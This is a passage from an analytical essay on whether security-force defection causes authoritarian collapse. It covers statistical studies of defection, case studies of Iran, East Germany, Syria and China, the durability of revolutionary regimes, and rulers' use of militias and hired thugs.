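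The Arab uprisings led Bellin to revise her account. In *Reconsidering the Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (2012), she still held that the will to repress was pivotal, but she added the emergence of huge protests that crossed class lines as a factor. Egypt fits poorly with the view that armies abandon only weak rulers. In January 2011 its economy was growing and it was still receiving American military aid. But Hosni Mubarak was 82, and many officers disliked the prospect of his son succeeding him.

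### How much defection improves a campaign's odds

The best-known estimate of how much defection adds to a campaign's chance of success comes from Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*. They collected 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and used one observation for each, from its peak year. A campaign succeeded if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the result. They counted only large, systematic breakdowns in carrying out the regime's orders as defections, not scattered desertions.

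Stephan and Chenoweth found that security force defections multiplied a nonviolent campaign's odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by 46. Among violent campaigns the effect was not statistically significant. For a nonviolent campaign with an even chance of success, a 46-fold increase in the odds would raise that chance from 50 percent to about 98 percent. Their 2011 book puts the increase in the probability of success at 60 percent, according to a review on the international relations website E-IR.

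The estimate of 46 also seems to depend on very few cases. Defections occurred in about 52 percent of successful nonviolent campaigns. If we ignore the other variables in the calculation, a ratio of 46 implies that defections occurred in about 2 percent of the failed ones. The calculation includes 94 nonviolent campaigns, so probably about one failed campaign had defections. Reclassifying two or three other failures as cases of defection would lower the estimate sharply.

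By the same figures, peaceful movements often win without a large defection. Stephan and Chenoweth report that 53 of every 100 nonviolent campaigns succeed, which works out to about 28 with such defections and 25 without. They suggest that civil servants and other civilians may have shifted their loyalty in some of these cases, including many of the 1989 revolutions in Europe.

They also warn that their design can't establish causality, because it doesn't record the order of events within a campaign. They counted all defections up to a campaign's end, so an army that mutinied in the first week looks the same as one that changed sides on the last day, when the outcome was already clear.

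Dahl, Gates and colleagues (2021) argue that movements choose peaceful or violent methods partly according to their chances of success. Organisers may be more willing to call a peaceful march if they believe that the police are wavering. If the march succeeds, the weakness that encouraged them to call it might be part of the reason, along with the defections that followed.

### What makes soldiers defect

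If soldiers side with whoever they expect to win, defection will predict an uprising's success very well without causing it. Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, argues that soldiers side with the opposition when they expect the government to fall. Sharon Erickson Nepstad similarly argues in *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring* that troops are influenced by whether they benefit from the regime and whether they think it is fragile. Even badly treated troops are unlikely to defect if they expect the state to withstand the uprising, and that expectation depends partly on how other countries react.

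An invented example shows how misleading the resulting correlation could be. Suppose 100 rulers face mass protests, 50 of them weak and 50 strong. Weak rulers fall 80 percent of the time and strong ones 20 percent, whatever their soldiers do. Armies refuse to defend 35 of the weak rulers but only five of the strong ones.

| | Weak rulers who fell | Strong rulers who fell | All rulers who fell |
|---|---|---|---|
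| Army refused | 28 of 35 | 1 of 5 | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| Army obeyed | 12 of 15 | 9 of 45 | 21 of 60 (35%) |

In this example, rulers fall twice as often when the army refuses, even though refusal has no effect. A researcher who could measure weakness would see this by comparing weak rulers only with other weak rulers. Stephan and Chenoweth controlled for overt foreign military aid against the campaign, which partly captures whether a ruler still has a patron, but they did not measure an empty treasury, a recent defeat or the ruler's health.

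There is also evidence that defection has causes that predate the crisis. Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, finds it more likely where a ruler had used a broad set of measures to protect himself against coups, such as splitting the forces into rival units and promoting officers for their loyalty. This might explain why some apparently stable regimes collapse quickly, since their rulers may have spent years making soldiers resentful. But rulers who expect coups are probably insecure already, and the same measures make armies less able to fight. A ruler could therefore lose because his army was incompetent, with defection as a by-product.

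Dworschak finds that dividing forces has the opposite effect, making defection less likely, when the purpose is to specialise, for example by training one force for war and another for internal security. He explains this partly by specialised forces' confidence that they can win. He points to Tunisia, where the army resented orders to help put down unrest in 1978 and 1984 but carried them out without any recorded insubordination. In 2011 it declined to save Ben Ali. The army's professional tradition can't explain the difference by itself, since it had that tradition on all three occasions.

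Researchers disagree about whether peaceful protest makes defection more likely. Stephan and Chenoweth found no statistically significant effect, but *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård, 2016) concludes that it makes defection much more likely. Part of the disagreement may arise because "defection" covers different acts. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) finds that nonviolent campaigns bring more shirking, public criticism of the regime and withdrawal of support, while desertion and side-switching are more common in violent campaigns.

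Shirking makes it particularly hard to tell whether refusal or weakness came first. A regime may begin to fail because policemen are quietly ignoring orders, while historians date the refusal to a general's announcement weeks later. The regime's weakness would then seem to precede the refusal that partly caused it.

### Iran, 1978–79

For most of 1978 Iran's army obeyed the Shah. Protests began in January, and on 8 September soldiers fired on a crowd in Tehran's Jaleh Square and killed dozens. Strikes then spread to the oil fields and by early November had cut output from nearly six million barrels a day to little more than one million. The Shah appointed a military government on 6 November and sent troops to the oil fields. Output recovered for a few weeks, but the workers walked out again in December.

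Desertions rose that month, and on 11 December soldiers at the Lavizan barracks in Tehran shot officers of the Imperial Guard, the Shah's elite force. The Shah left Iran on 16 January 1979. On 9 February air force technicians mutinied at a base in Tehran, and civilians took weapons from military stores. Two days later the generals declared the army neutral, and the government the Shah had left behind collapsed.

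Iran's generals gave up 26 days after the Shah left the country. Most of the army was still obeying when he left, so a fully obedient force might not have kept him in Tehran. He was reluctant to order a massacre, he had cancer, unknown to the public, and Washington had concluded that he should go. But he may have been reluctant partly because he doubted his conscripts, whom Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the exiled leader of the opposition, had urged to desert.

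Obedient troops would probably have made more difference in February, when they could have held the capital for longer. They would still have faced a country on strike, and would have found it harder to replace oil workers than to shoot them. Gleditsch, Olar and Radean argue in *Going, going, gone?* (2022) that mass noncompliance threatens rulers directly, by making a country hard to govern, and indirectly, by dividing the elite. Oil output recovered in November, which suggests that force could get some Iranians back to work, though not for long.

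Iran is a hard case for Skocpol's theory. The Shah had not lost a war, and he had large oil revenues until the strikes cut them. Skocpol acknowledged in a 1982 article that the Shah's army had become ineffective without a foreign defeat. The Shah's illness and indecision are the main weaknesses that might have preceded the protests. Once the protests began, the strikes, his hesitation and the desertions probably reinforced one another.

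### East Germany, 1989

East Germany had lost Soviet backing before its police faced the decisive crowd. In 1953, Soviet tanks had crushed an uprising that the East German police couldn't contain. In July 1989, Mikhail Gorbachev publicly ruled out the use of force within alliances. Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans in September, and tens of thousands left for the West. On 9 October, the authorities held back when protesters marched in Leipzig.

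Erich Honecker lost his post on 18 October, and on 9 November border guards in Berlin, who had no clear instructions, opened the crossings to the crowds. The communist leadership resigned in early December, and the country held a free election the following March.

Scholars disagree about what the security forces did. Dworschak, citing Nepstad, writes that Gorbachev's inaction spurred large-scale defections, and Eschenauer-Engler lists the army among those that defected. Stephan and Chenoweth's suggestion that loyalties shifted mainly among civilians fits Leipzig better. Apart from some of the militiamen, the forces there reported for duty, and nobody tested their obedience with a clear order to attack. The leaders' doubts about Moscow also played a part in Honecker's removal. Gleditsch and his co-authors note that some of the politicians who planned it worried that his hard line was alienating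 the Soviet Union.

A fully obedient force could probably have cleared the streets of Leipzig, as China's army had cleared Beijing in June, but it couldn't have solved the government's financial problems. At the end of October its own planners told the leadership that merely stopping the growth of foreign debt would mean cutting living standards by 25 to 30 percent in 1990. A massacre would also have put West German credit at risk.

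This makes East Germany the best of the three cases for the view that refusal was a symptom of weakness. But the argument is incomplete, because Cuba's government survived losing the same patron and much of its income soon afterwards. Hardship was more dangerous to the East German regime because its people had a rich democracy next door that would accept them as citizens. A crackdown might have kept the regime in power for years longer, but it is difficult to say how many.

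### Syria, 2011–2024

Syria had the longest interval between the first orders to shoot and the regime's collapse. Protests began in March 2011. Many soldiers deserted, but the army's core units kept fighting for Bashar al-Assad.

The loyalty of Assad's core forces was not enough to keep him safe in 2015 without Russian air support. That July he publicly admitted a shortage of soldiers, even though militias and foreign fighters had filled some of the gaps. Russia began bombing his opponents in September, and he recovered much of the country over the next few years.

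By late 2024 Assad's position had worsened, and soldiers could feel it. The currency had collapsed, and many of them earned a few tens of dollars a month. Russia was occupied with its war in Ukraine, and Israel had killed most of the leaders of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that had fought for Assad. On 27 November rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked in the north. They took Aleppo within days and Hama on 5 December, then entered Damascus on 8 December as Assad fled to Moscow. Many soldiers had abandoned their posts, taken off their uniforms and gone home.

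Assad ordered a 50 percent pay rise for career soldiers on 4 December. By Myerson's formula, soldiers need 80 percent more pay when their leader's chance of winning drops from 90 to 50 percent, and Assad's chances had probably fallen further.

If the army had fought as hard in December 2024 as it had in 2012, Assad would probably have survived the offensive. The attackers had no air force, his soldiers outnumbered them on paper, and the front lines had hardly moved in the previous four years. His government's poverty and the loss of effective foreign help came first, but they brought him down largely because they led soldiers to stop fighting. Obedient troops might not have restored his finances or held the country indefinitely, but they would almost certainly have kept him in Damascus beyond 8 December.

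### How chance postings could settle the question

To measure the effect of refusal, researchers need refusals that happened for reasons unrelated to the ruler's prospects. Troop postings might provide them. Suppose an army rotates its units among garrison towns on a schedule fixed before any unrest. When protests break out, it is then somewhat random which towns have soldiers from the area, who are more likely to refuse, and which have soldiers from far away.

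Imagine 40 such towns, 20 with local soldiers and 20 with outsiders. Soldiers refuse orders in ten of the towns with local troops and in two of the others. The government loses control of 12 towns with local troops and five of the others. The local postings have produced eight more refusals and seven more lost towns. Dividing seven by eight suggests that each additional refusal raised the chance of losing that town by almost 90 percentage points. If the government had lost about five towns in each group, refusal would appear to have made no difference.

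This works only under some demanding conditions:

- The ruler must not have moved doubtful units once the protests began, as China's leaders may have done in 1989.
- Local soldiers must affect the result only by refusing. If people march because they expect soldiers from their own town to hold fire, the estimate will be too high.
- Events in one town must not decide what happens in another. In a real uprising, news of one mutiny travels quickly.

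Even a well-run study of this kind would show only how refusal affects control of a town, and a regime might lose several towns and survive. Comparisons between whole regimes have to rely on rougher matches, such as rulers with similar money trouble but different armies. Venezuela's economy had shrunk by more than half when mass protests broke out in 2019, but the army stayed loyal to Nicolás Maduro and he remained in office. That is what we would expect if economic weakness is most dangerous to a ruler when it leads his soldiers to abandon him.

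Such comparisons also omit rulers whose forces look so loyal that nobody rises against them. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* finds that major peaceful uprisings are less likely where the ruler has personalised his security forces, and it treats personalisation as a sign that those forces are loyal. Studies of uprisings therefore include too few dependable armies and may understate how much such an army helps a ruler. Better records of timing would help researchers study the uprisings that do occur. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) provides a new dataset on disloyalty, but researchers cannot learn from a list of refusals what would have happened if the same soldiers had obeyed.

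## Repressive regimes whose security forces never broke

Some rulers have kept their armies' loyalty through disasters as bad as those that cost other rulers theirs. Nicholas II fell in 1917 after years of war had worn out his troops. Joseph Stalin ignored repeated warnings of a German invasion, and in June 1941 he lost vast areas of the Soviet Union to it. He withdrew to his country house, where, by one account, colleagues found him slumped in an armchair, apparently expecting arrest. Neither they nor the army moved against him. Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, the opening chapter of their book *Revolution and Dictatorship*, use this episode to introduce a small group of regimes that have been unusually hard to bring down.

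### How long revolutionary regimes last

Levitsky and Way study autocracies born of social revolution, meaning that a mass movement from outside the state violently overthrew the old regime, the old state collapsed, and the new rulers quickly set about transforming society. This definition excludes military coups. It also excludes Nazi Germany, because Hitler came to power through existing institutions. Of the 355 autocracies since 1900 on their list, they classify 20 as revolutionary, including the Soviet Union, China, Cuba, Vietnam and Iran.

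Seventy-one percent of these regimes lasted at least 30 years, compared with 19 percent of other autocracies, and they were about a fifth as likely to collapse in any given year. Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II* gives average lifespans of nearly 40 years for these regimes and 15 years for the others. These figures slightly overstate how long revolutionary regimes last, because Finland's regime of 1918 and Hungary's of 1919 fell within months, too soon to be included in the list of 355. Counting them would lower the 71 percent to about 64 percent.

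Nine of the 20 regimes were still in power when the book came out. Military defeat had destroyed four within about five years of their founding. Five more ended between 1990 and 2000, through lost elections or the collapse of communism. Only two, in Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau, fell to their own armed forces, although coups were the main cause of regime collapse during the Cold War.

### Armies that a party built

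Levitsky and Way trace this loyalty to the wars that revolutions provoke. New revolutionary governments are usually weak, but they seize land, repudiate debts or try to export their revolution, which makes them powerful enemies. Seventeen of the 20 soon faced a civil or foreign war. Those that survived tended to emerge with a united leadership, large and loyal security forces, and few rival organisations left in society. Levitsky and Way call these the three pillars of durable authoritarian rule.

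The army is loyal largely because the revolutionaries built it. The old army has dissolved or gone home, so veterans of the struggle fill the new officer corps and often also hold high posts in the party. The party can also place its own officers, called political commissars, in every unit to work beside the commanders and watch them.

It is much harder to impose party control on an army that already exists. In Ghana, Kwame Nkrumah tried to introduce commissars and party cells into the forces he had inherited from the British. Officers resisted strongly, and their resentment contributed to the coup that removed him in 1966. Stalin, by contrast, purged about 90 percent of his top officers in 1937 and 1938 without facing any challenge from the army.

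The statistics support part of this account. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) estimates that coup attempts were about 43 percent less frequent in revolutionary regimes than in other autocracies with similar income, growth, population and oil wealth. Its evidence that revolutions produce bigger armies is weaker. It compares six countries with weighted averages of others that had followed a similar path before the revolution. The army became clearly larger than expected in Cuba and slightly larger in Rwanda, but in Cambodia, China, Iran and Nicaragua it was about the same size or smaller. These counts leave out much of the police and militia, but they suggest that the rulers' advantage depended more on who served than on the size of the army.

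China's revolution wiped out the local gentry, churches, secret societies and clan networks that might have organised resistance. Protest can still break out in such a country, as it did in 1989, but it is harder to sustain, so soldiers receive fewer orders to fire on crowds. Their unbroken record of obedience may partly reflect how rarely they have received such orders.

### Secret police, stalled careers and shared guilt

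Good intelligence also spares a ruler from testing whether his troops will obey. In her dissertation, *Coercive Institutions and State Violence under Authoritarianism* (2013), Greitens argues that rulers design their security agencies to counter whichever threat looks larger when they take power, rivals or crowds, and then find the design hard to change. She compares Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea with communist North Korea and China. In Taiwan, Chiang Kai-shek's forces killed thousands in the early years, but the regime executed almost nobody in the last two decades of authoritarian rule. In the Philippines, violence rose steadily under Marcos. The United States had pressed both governments to reduce violence.

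Where agents have informants throughout society, Greitens writes, "intelligence becomes a substitute for violence". A policeman who has to open a file on a neighbour faces a much easier moral choice than a soldier who has to shoot her. But loyal forces don't guarantee that a regime will last. Taiwan's security forces never deserted its rulers, who still began to give up their monopoly on power in the late 1980s.

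Rulers who want more violence can appeal to their officers' ambition. Greitens notes that about 18 people a year died under Brazil's military junta and 1,280 a year under Argentina's. In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, Adam Scharpf and Christian Gläßel (2020) studied the careers of all 4,287 officers who served in Argentina between 1975 and 1983. Officers who had done badly at the military academy struggled to get promoted and risked discharge. The secret police took part in the regime's kidnappings, torture and killings, and these officers were more likely than their classmates to join it because the work could rescue their careers.

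This evidence shows who joined, but not whether the recruits were crueller than other officers or merely had more to lose. Either way, the junta needed a promotion system that left some officers behind and a unit that would take them, rather than fanatics.

Men who have carried out repression share their ruler's fear of what a new government would do to them. Levitsky and Way point out that the same fear can also lead officers to resist an order to shoot, because they expect prosecution or public revenge. A soldier with a clean record can protect himself by refusing, while one who has already killed may be safer if the regime survives. The link that Croissant and colleagues found between past abuses and firing on protesters fits this reasoning, but the abusive armies may have been more brutal to begin with.

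### China in 1989

The trial of General Xu Qinxian shows commissars at work. A six-hour video of the trial appeared online on 25 November 2025, according to Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025). Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the hearing to 17 March 1990.

Xu had just left hospital, where he had been with kidney stones, when he received his orders on the afternoon of 18 May 1989. His superiors wanted 15,000 men of the 38th Group Army in Beijing by 20 May, with 200 to 300 armoured vehicles. In the transcript that Human Rights in China published, he recalls asking what the "other weapons" in the order were and being told they were heavy machine guns.

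Xu objected that the protests were a mass political movement and needed a political solution. If the leaders had to use force, he said, the police and armed police should be enough, and field troops could wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. He also worried that soldiers would be unable to tell good people from bad ones in a crowd. When the region's political commissar, Liu Zhenhua, insisted that he pass the order on, Xu replied that his superiors could appoint him and also dismiss him.

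He then telephoned Wang Fuyi, the commissar of his own army, relayed the order and said he would not carry it out himself. Wang now had a valid order, and the party needed only another officer to command. A deputy commissar visited Xu in hospital but failed to change his mind. The 38th Group Army went to Beijing without him, and by most accounts its troops did much of the killing on the road to Tiananmen Square. The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* reports that hundreds of unarmed people were killed on 3 and 4 June, or thousands by some estimates.

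In court Xu stressed how little he had obstructed the order. He said the unit should resolutely execute it, but that he personally was unwilling to take part. His lawyer called this "passive non-execution" and argued it was less serious than inciting a rebellion. The prosecutors also accused Xu of saying that the state, not the party, should issue such an order, which he denied. The accusation was grave because China's army answers to the party.

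Xu had avoided ordering his 15,000 men to stay in barracks, the step that might have mattered most. Nobody knows whether they would have followed him or Wang. His case shows that a party army can withstand a senior general's refusal if he steps aside, but not what happens if he resists.

Levitsky and Way argue that the older leaders also mattered, because these veterans of the revolution saw the protests as a fight that one side had to lose and united the party behind force. They expect leaders to become less willing to use open violence as the founders die. In the Soviet Union, large-scale shooting of protesters became much rarer after the mid-1960s, and by the late 1980s Soviet leaders struggled to get the armed forces to suppress unrest.

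### North Korea

One-man regimes are usually short-lived, but North Korea's is the oldest surviving dictatorship outside the monarchies, according to Song and Wright's *The North Korean Autocracy in Comparative Perspective*. They measure how far its leaders concentrated power by combining ten indicators, such as whether the leader personally controls the security apparatus and whether the party's executive committee merely approves his decisions. By this measure, the Kim family has ruled more personally, and more consistently so, than the leaders of China or Vietnam.

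Song and Wright attribute this to how the regime began. Soviet troops ended Japanese rule in the north in 1945, so the Korean communists never had to join forces to seize power. They remained divided among men with Soviet connections, men who had fought beside the Chinese communists, and refugees from the south. Kim Il-sung could bargain with each faction separately and use them to spy on one another. He subdued the army and then the party, largely within his first decade in power.

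Purges usually weaken an army, which makes them dangerous for a ruler with enemies abroad. Kim faced less of this risk because China had sent troops to defend him in the Korean War. His rivals also found it harder to coordinate against him because there were two foreign patrons.

This resembles the reverse of Myerson's model, in which captains protect one another by meeting at court. Kim's officers had divided loyalties and reason to distrust each other. Song and Wright's history covers a single case, and their index measures the concentration of power better than the private feelings of the men who serve the regime. North Korean soldiers may be devoted or terrified, and an outside observer would see obedience either way.

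### Iran since 2009

Iran's record is more informative because its rulers have repeatedly ordered their forces against large crowds. The Revolutionary Guard, which the new government created in 1979 alongside the regular army, and the Basij, its volunteer militia, carried out what Levitsky and Way call high-intensity repression against the protests that followed a disputed presidential election in 2009 and a rise in fuel prices in 2019. In 2022 a young woman, Mahsa Amini, died in the custody of the morality police, which set off months of unrest. Rights groups counted hundreds of dead in both 2019 and 2022, and no major unit changed sides.

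The next uprising began on 28 December 2025 and was far deadlier. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes a coordinated escalation after 8 January and reports at least 400 bodies visible in videos from a single forensic centre south of Tehran. A UN fact-finding mission later found that the protests reached more than 200 cities and that security forces killed people in all 31 provinces. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN* (2026) summarises the mission's evidence that men fired from rooftops and that protesters were shot from behind as they fled.

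Iran's government put the death toll from the suppression of the January protests at 3,117. The group Iran Human Rights has documented more than 4,200 deaths, according to *More Than 4,200 Killed in the Suppression of Iran's January Protests* in the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The group traced 3,356 of them to 8 and 9 January, about 91 percent of those it could date.

Killing on this scale, in two days and in almost every province, required a great many men to obey at the same time. Some may have refused. The authorities cut off the internet on 8 January for more than five months, according to The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026), so a unit that stayed in its barracks might have escaped notice. If there were refusals, they didn't stop the crackdown.

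Levitsky and Way expected revolutionary regimes to become less willing to use open violence, and thought later generations in Iran would find it harder to repeat the suppression of the 2009 protests. That expectation fits poorly with January 2026, when Iran's security forces killed far more people, even though anyone who was 18 when the Iran–Iraq War ended in 1988 was by then in his mid-fifties. But men of the founding generation still led the state, so the prediction may yet prove right.

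The United States and Israel have since attacked Iran, on 28 February. Ali Khamenei, supreme leader since 1989, has died, and Arab media were discussing his funeral by early July. The regime has so far outlasted him. The National reports that between March and August the authorities executed at least 29 men over the protests, after expedited trials, and that more than 70 other people remained at imminent risk of execution. Officials allegedly made some families sign false statements that their dead relatives had been state agents. Andres Ilves (2026), in *Six Months On*, writes that the official story of martyred soldiers and foreign-backed terrorist cells can no longer be challenged inside Iran. That story helps protect the men who fired on protesters from both shame and prosecution.

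### Regimes that looked as firm and fell

These three cases are a poor guide to autocracies in general, because only 18 of the 355 autocracies in the dataset, or 5 percent, are revolutionary. In *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2023), a review of the book of the same name, the political scientist Martin Dimitrov counts only six of these 18 as having all three pillars, and Iran is not one of the six.

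Dimitrov also questions which regimes belong in the comparison. Levitsky and Way leave out 13 because foreign powers controlled them, and nine of those were communist. He thinks that eight of the nine had all three pillars too, the exception being Poland, where independent organisations survived. His purpose is to show that communist rule may itself produce durable regimes. But his additions also include most of the governments that collapsed around 1989:

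| | Still in power in 2022 | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Levitsky and Way's cases with all three pillars | Angola, China, Cuba, Vietnam | Albania, Soviet Union |
| Dimitrov's additions | Laos, North Korea | Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Mongolia, Romania |

Eight of the 14 fell, all within a few years of 1989. Most had lasted four decades or more, so the pillars may well explain why they endured. But an observer in 1985 who judged them safe because of their loyal armies and crushed oppositions would have been wrong about more than half. In August 1991, when hardliners in the Soviet Union, the world's oldest party-state, tried to seize power in Moscow, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building.

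Levitsky and Way could answer that the Eastern European armies had depended on Moscow, whereas China's and Vietnam's had won their own wars. This is plausible and fits their view that loyalty comes from a shared struggle. But their measure of loyalty makes the theory hard to refute. They call a military loyal if it consistently supports the regime, even in crises, and has had almost no coup attempts or rebellions, so an army that deserts its rulers is classed as disloyal after the fact. A fairer test would rate the armies' loyalty before the crisis.

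The statistical result also depends partly on a few very old regimes. When Lachapelle and colleagues drop Mexico, the Soviet Union, China and Vietnam and control for regime type, the estimated advantage of revolutionary regimes shrinks and loses statistical significance. Controlling for regime type may be too strict, because a powerful ruling party is partly a product of revolution. Without that control, the advantage remains significant even when they also drop Cuba and Algeria.

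### What loyalty cost

Levitsky and Way's cases suggest that rulers can make their forces very dependable, but that few have had that option. Seventeen of the revolutionary governments pressed on with radical change, and four of those lost a war that destroyed them. The other three governments, in Algeria, Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau, retreated from their more radical measures. They avoided such a defeat but ended up with less dependable armies, and the armed forces eventually took power in Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau.

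A loyal army takes much more effort to build than to use. When the commander of one of China's best armies refused to carry out orders in 1989, the country's leaders worked around him with a telephone call. They could do so only because the party had spent decades building an army in which commissars shared authority with commanders. Kim Il-sung avoided some of that work because the Soviet Union installed him and China defended him. Nkrumah had neither a revolutionary army nor a foreign one, and his attempt to secure the same loyalty by decree helped to bring him down.

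Argentina's generals found it easier to win the loyalty of officers with few other career prospects. That loyalty was enough for kidnapping people at night, which takes only a few men, who don't have to face the public. It didn't give the generals an army that would fight to keep them in office, and they began to hand over power after losing the Falklands War in 1982.

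## Militias and hired thugs as substitutes for regular forces

A ruler who has no party army can often recruit pro-government militias or hired thugs within weeks. If he sends soldiers, everybody knows who gave the order, but he can describe a gang in plain clothes as angry citizens. Gangs are also cheap, since he doesn't have to house or train them and can stop paying when the job is done. He can choose men from another sect, region or country, who have no ties to the victims. He can also choose men with few scruples or a lot to gain, such as criminals who expect the police to leave them alone in return.

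Recruiting strangers and criminals helps a ruler who fears that his soldiers will refuse orders. But militias are also cheap and deniable, which would appeal to him even if his soldiers always obeyed, so his use of one is weak evidence that he doubts his army.

### How common militias are

Carey, Mitchell and Will Lowe found 332 militias in 88 of 178 countries between 1981 and 2007, as they report in *States, the security sector, and the monopoly of violence*. At least one militia was present in 1,403 of the 4,035 country-years they tabulate (one country in one year), or 35 percent. The countries with militias included democracies such as India, which has village defence committees.

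News reports named armed opponents as targets of 61 percent of these militias, unarmed opponents as targets of 37 percent and other civilians as targets of 35 percent, and many groups had more than one kind of target. An insurgency can leave an army short of men and local knowledge, and many governments probably formed militias to fill those gaps rather than because they feared soldiers would refuse to fire on a crowd.

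Members of the security forces belonged to 12 percent of the groups in the Pro-Government Militias database. A government that sends out its own policemen in plain clothes evidently has men who will obey, and probably wants to hide who they are. The project also finds that militias created by governments are mostly local and often consist of current or former security men, which fits poorly with the idea that rulers mainly want strangers.

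According to IDOS (2016), a German institute for development research, torture, killings and disappearances are systematically more common where militias operate. Militias may be more brutal than regular forces, but governments that plan to be brutal may also be more likely to recruit them.

The link to civil war is just as hard to interpret. Militias were present in 81 percent of country-years with a civil war and in 24 percent of those without one. After controlling for income, population, ethnic exclusion and several other factors, Carey, Mitchell and Lowe estimate that having a militia multiplies the odds of civil war by about 4.2. If a country had a 5 percent chance of civil war without a militia, its chance with one would be about 18 percent. They caution that causation may run both ways, since governments at war have good reason to arm their supporters.

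### Volunteers, sectarian gangs and men paid by the day

The Basij, Iran's volunteer militia, began as a mass organisation of believers. Ayatollah Khomeini called for volunteers after the 1979 revolution, when the new government distrusted the army that had served the Shah, and many of them went to the front in the war with Iraq. After the war the Basij increasingly worked inside Iran. Its members come from neighbourhoods, schools and mosques, so they can watch and intimidate people in places where an army unit would stand out and know much less. During the protests of January 2026, members of parliament wanted Basij patrols back on the streets of Tehran and other cities, according to Proto Thema's *Who are the Basij militias who are spreading terror among protesters* (2026).

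The Basij has worked well for Iran's rulers, who have survived every wave of protest so far. But belief seems to motivate its members less than it once did. The NESA Center's *Institutional Attrition and Coercive Resilience* (2026) describes a growing dependence on material incentives and reports that the government brought in foreign Shia militias to suppress Iranian civilians. Iran's rulers may have doubted that their own volunteers would do the work, or they may have needed more men. The Basij's commander was killed in the war with the United States and Israel in March 2026.

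In Syria, the regime relied more on sect and patronage. The word *shabiha* originally referred to smuggling gangs from the Assad family's home region on the coast, and many members were Alawites, like the Assads. According to the Militias Guidebook, Hafez al-Assad used them against Muslim Brotherhood rebels from 1979 to 1982, and his son Bashar revived them in 2011 to attack and intimidate protesters. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Shabiha Militias and the Destruction of Syria* puts their strength at close to 10,000. That is about one for every 2,000 Syrians, roughly the Gestapo's ratio of staff to population.

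Syria is fairly good evidence that rulers use militias because they fear refusal. Most conscripts were Sunni, as were most protesters, and by most accounts commanders kept many units in barracks because they didn't trust them. The pro-government militias known as shabiha would do things that those units might have refused to do. In May 2012 more than 100 civilians, many of them children, were killed in the Houla area, and UN investigators blamed government forces and shabiha.

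The shabiha were more than hired gangsters. Carnegie Endowment (2015) argues that they represented a real mobilisation of a significant minority of Syrians, partly along sectarian lines. Some groups formed spontaneously, while intelligence services and businessmen recruited others. Assad's government later gave some of these groups formal status and merged them into a National Defence Force. They helped Assad survive the early years of the war, though their violence probably also helped turn the protests into a war.

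In Egypt, the timing suggests most clearly that hired thugs were used because the army would not act. The police and ruling-party candidates had long used such thugs, known as *baltagiya*, to beat demonstrators and frighten voters. On 28 January 2011 protesters overwhelmed the police in Cairo. On 31 January the army said it would not use force against the protesters. Two days later men with clubs, some of them on horses and camels, attacked the crowd in Tahrir Square while most of the soldiers nearby stood aside. Some attackers had reportedly received about 50 Egyptian pounds, less than $10. Protesters said they had found police identity cards on men they caught.

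About a dozen people died in the attack, but the protesters held the square. The violence lost Hosni Mubarak much of the sympathy he had won the night before by promising not to run again, and he resigned nine days later. It is still unclear who organised the attack, because in 2012 a court acquitted all the officials and businessmen charged with it.

In China, local governments hire thugs for much smaller jobs, driving farmers and homeowners off their property. Lynette Ong's *Outsourcing repression* studies these land seizures and housing demolitions using 200 interviews from 2011 to 2019 and an event dataset. Ong told Macdonald (2023) that paying outsiders gives officials deniability: "If things go wrong, they can blame someone else." Local governments are also reluctant to use the police because the work is unpopular and often illegal, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2018).

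This reluctance comes from the officials. Nothing in Ong's (2018) account requires the police to refuse orders, and the same state ordered an army into Beijing in 1989. Ong argues that weak states hire thugs mostly because they lack coercive capacity, while strong states do it to evade responsibility. She adds that the arrangement works only while the state stays in control. Thugs can use more violence than officials wanted, which may provoke the resistance officials hoped to avoid.

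### How far a substitute protects a ruler

Sudan's 2019 uprising is the clearest example of how little soldiers' sympathy may protect a crowd when rulers can send another force. In April, some soldiers shielded the protesters' camp in Khartoum from the security services. Eight weeks later, the Rapid Support Forces, which grew out of the Janjaweed militias that had terrorised Darfur, led the massacre that destroyed the camp.

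A militia is a useful substitute for the army only if it fails for different reasons. Suppose the army refuses orders in 30 of 100 crises and the militia fails in 30. If the failures are unrelated, both will fail in about nine crises. But if enormous crowds cause both to fail, they may fail in the same 30, and the militia adds nothing. Large crowds do seem to defeat both. Soldiers may balk at shooting thousands of people, and men with clubs can't disperse them, as happened in Cairo. In Bangladesh in July 2024, the ruling party's student wing attacked demonstrators at Dhaka University, and the protests grew.

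Militias are more effective against single households, or against people who have not yet formed a crowd. A dozen thugs can frighten a family into leaving its house, and a Basij member can report a neighbour who is planning to march.

But militias can become dangerous to the ruler. Omar al-Bashir of Sudan turned the Janjaweed into the Rapid Support Forces in 2013, partly as a counterweight to his own army. Their commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, joined the officers who removed Bashir in 2019, and went to war with the army in 2023. *Snakes In the Backyard* (Satpute 2026) lists other groups that governments cultivated and that later contested power or extracted concessions, including paramilitaries in Colombia. In such cases enforcers still constrain the ruler, but these enforcers may have even less sympathy for the public than soldiers do.

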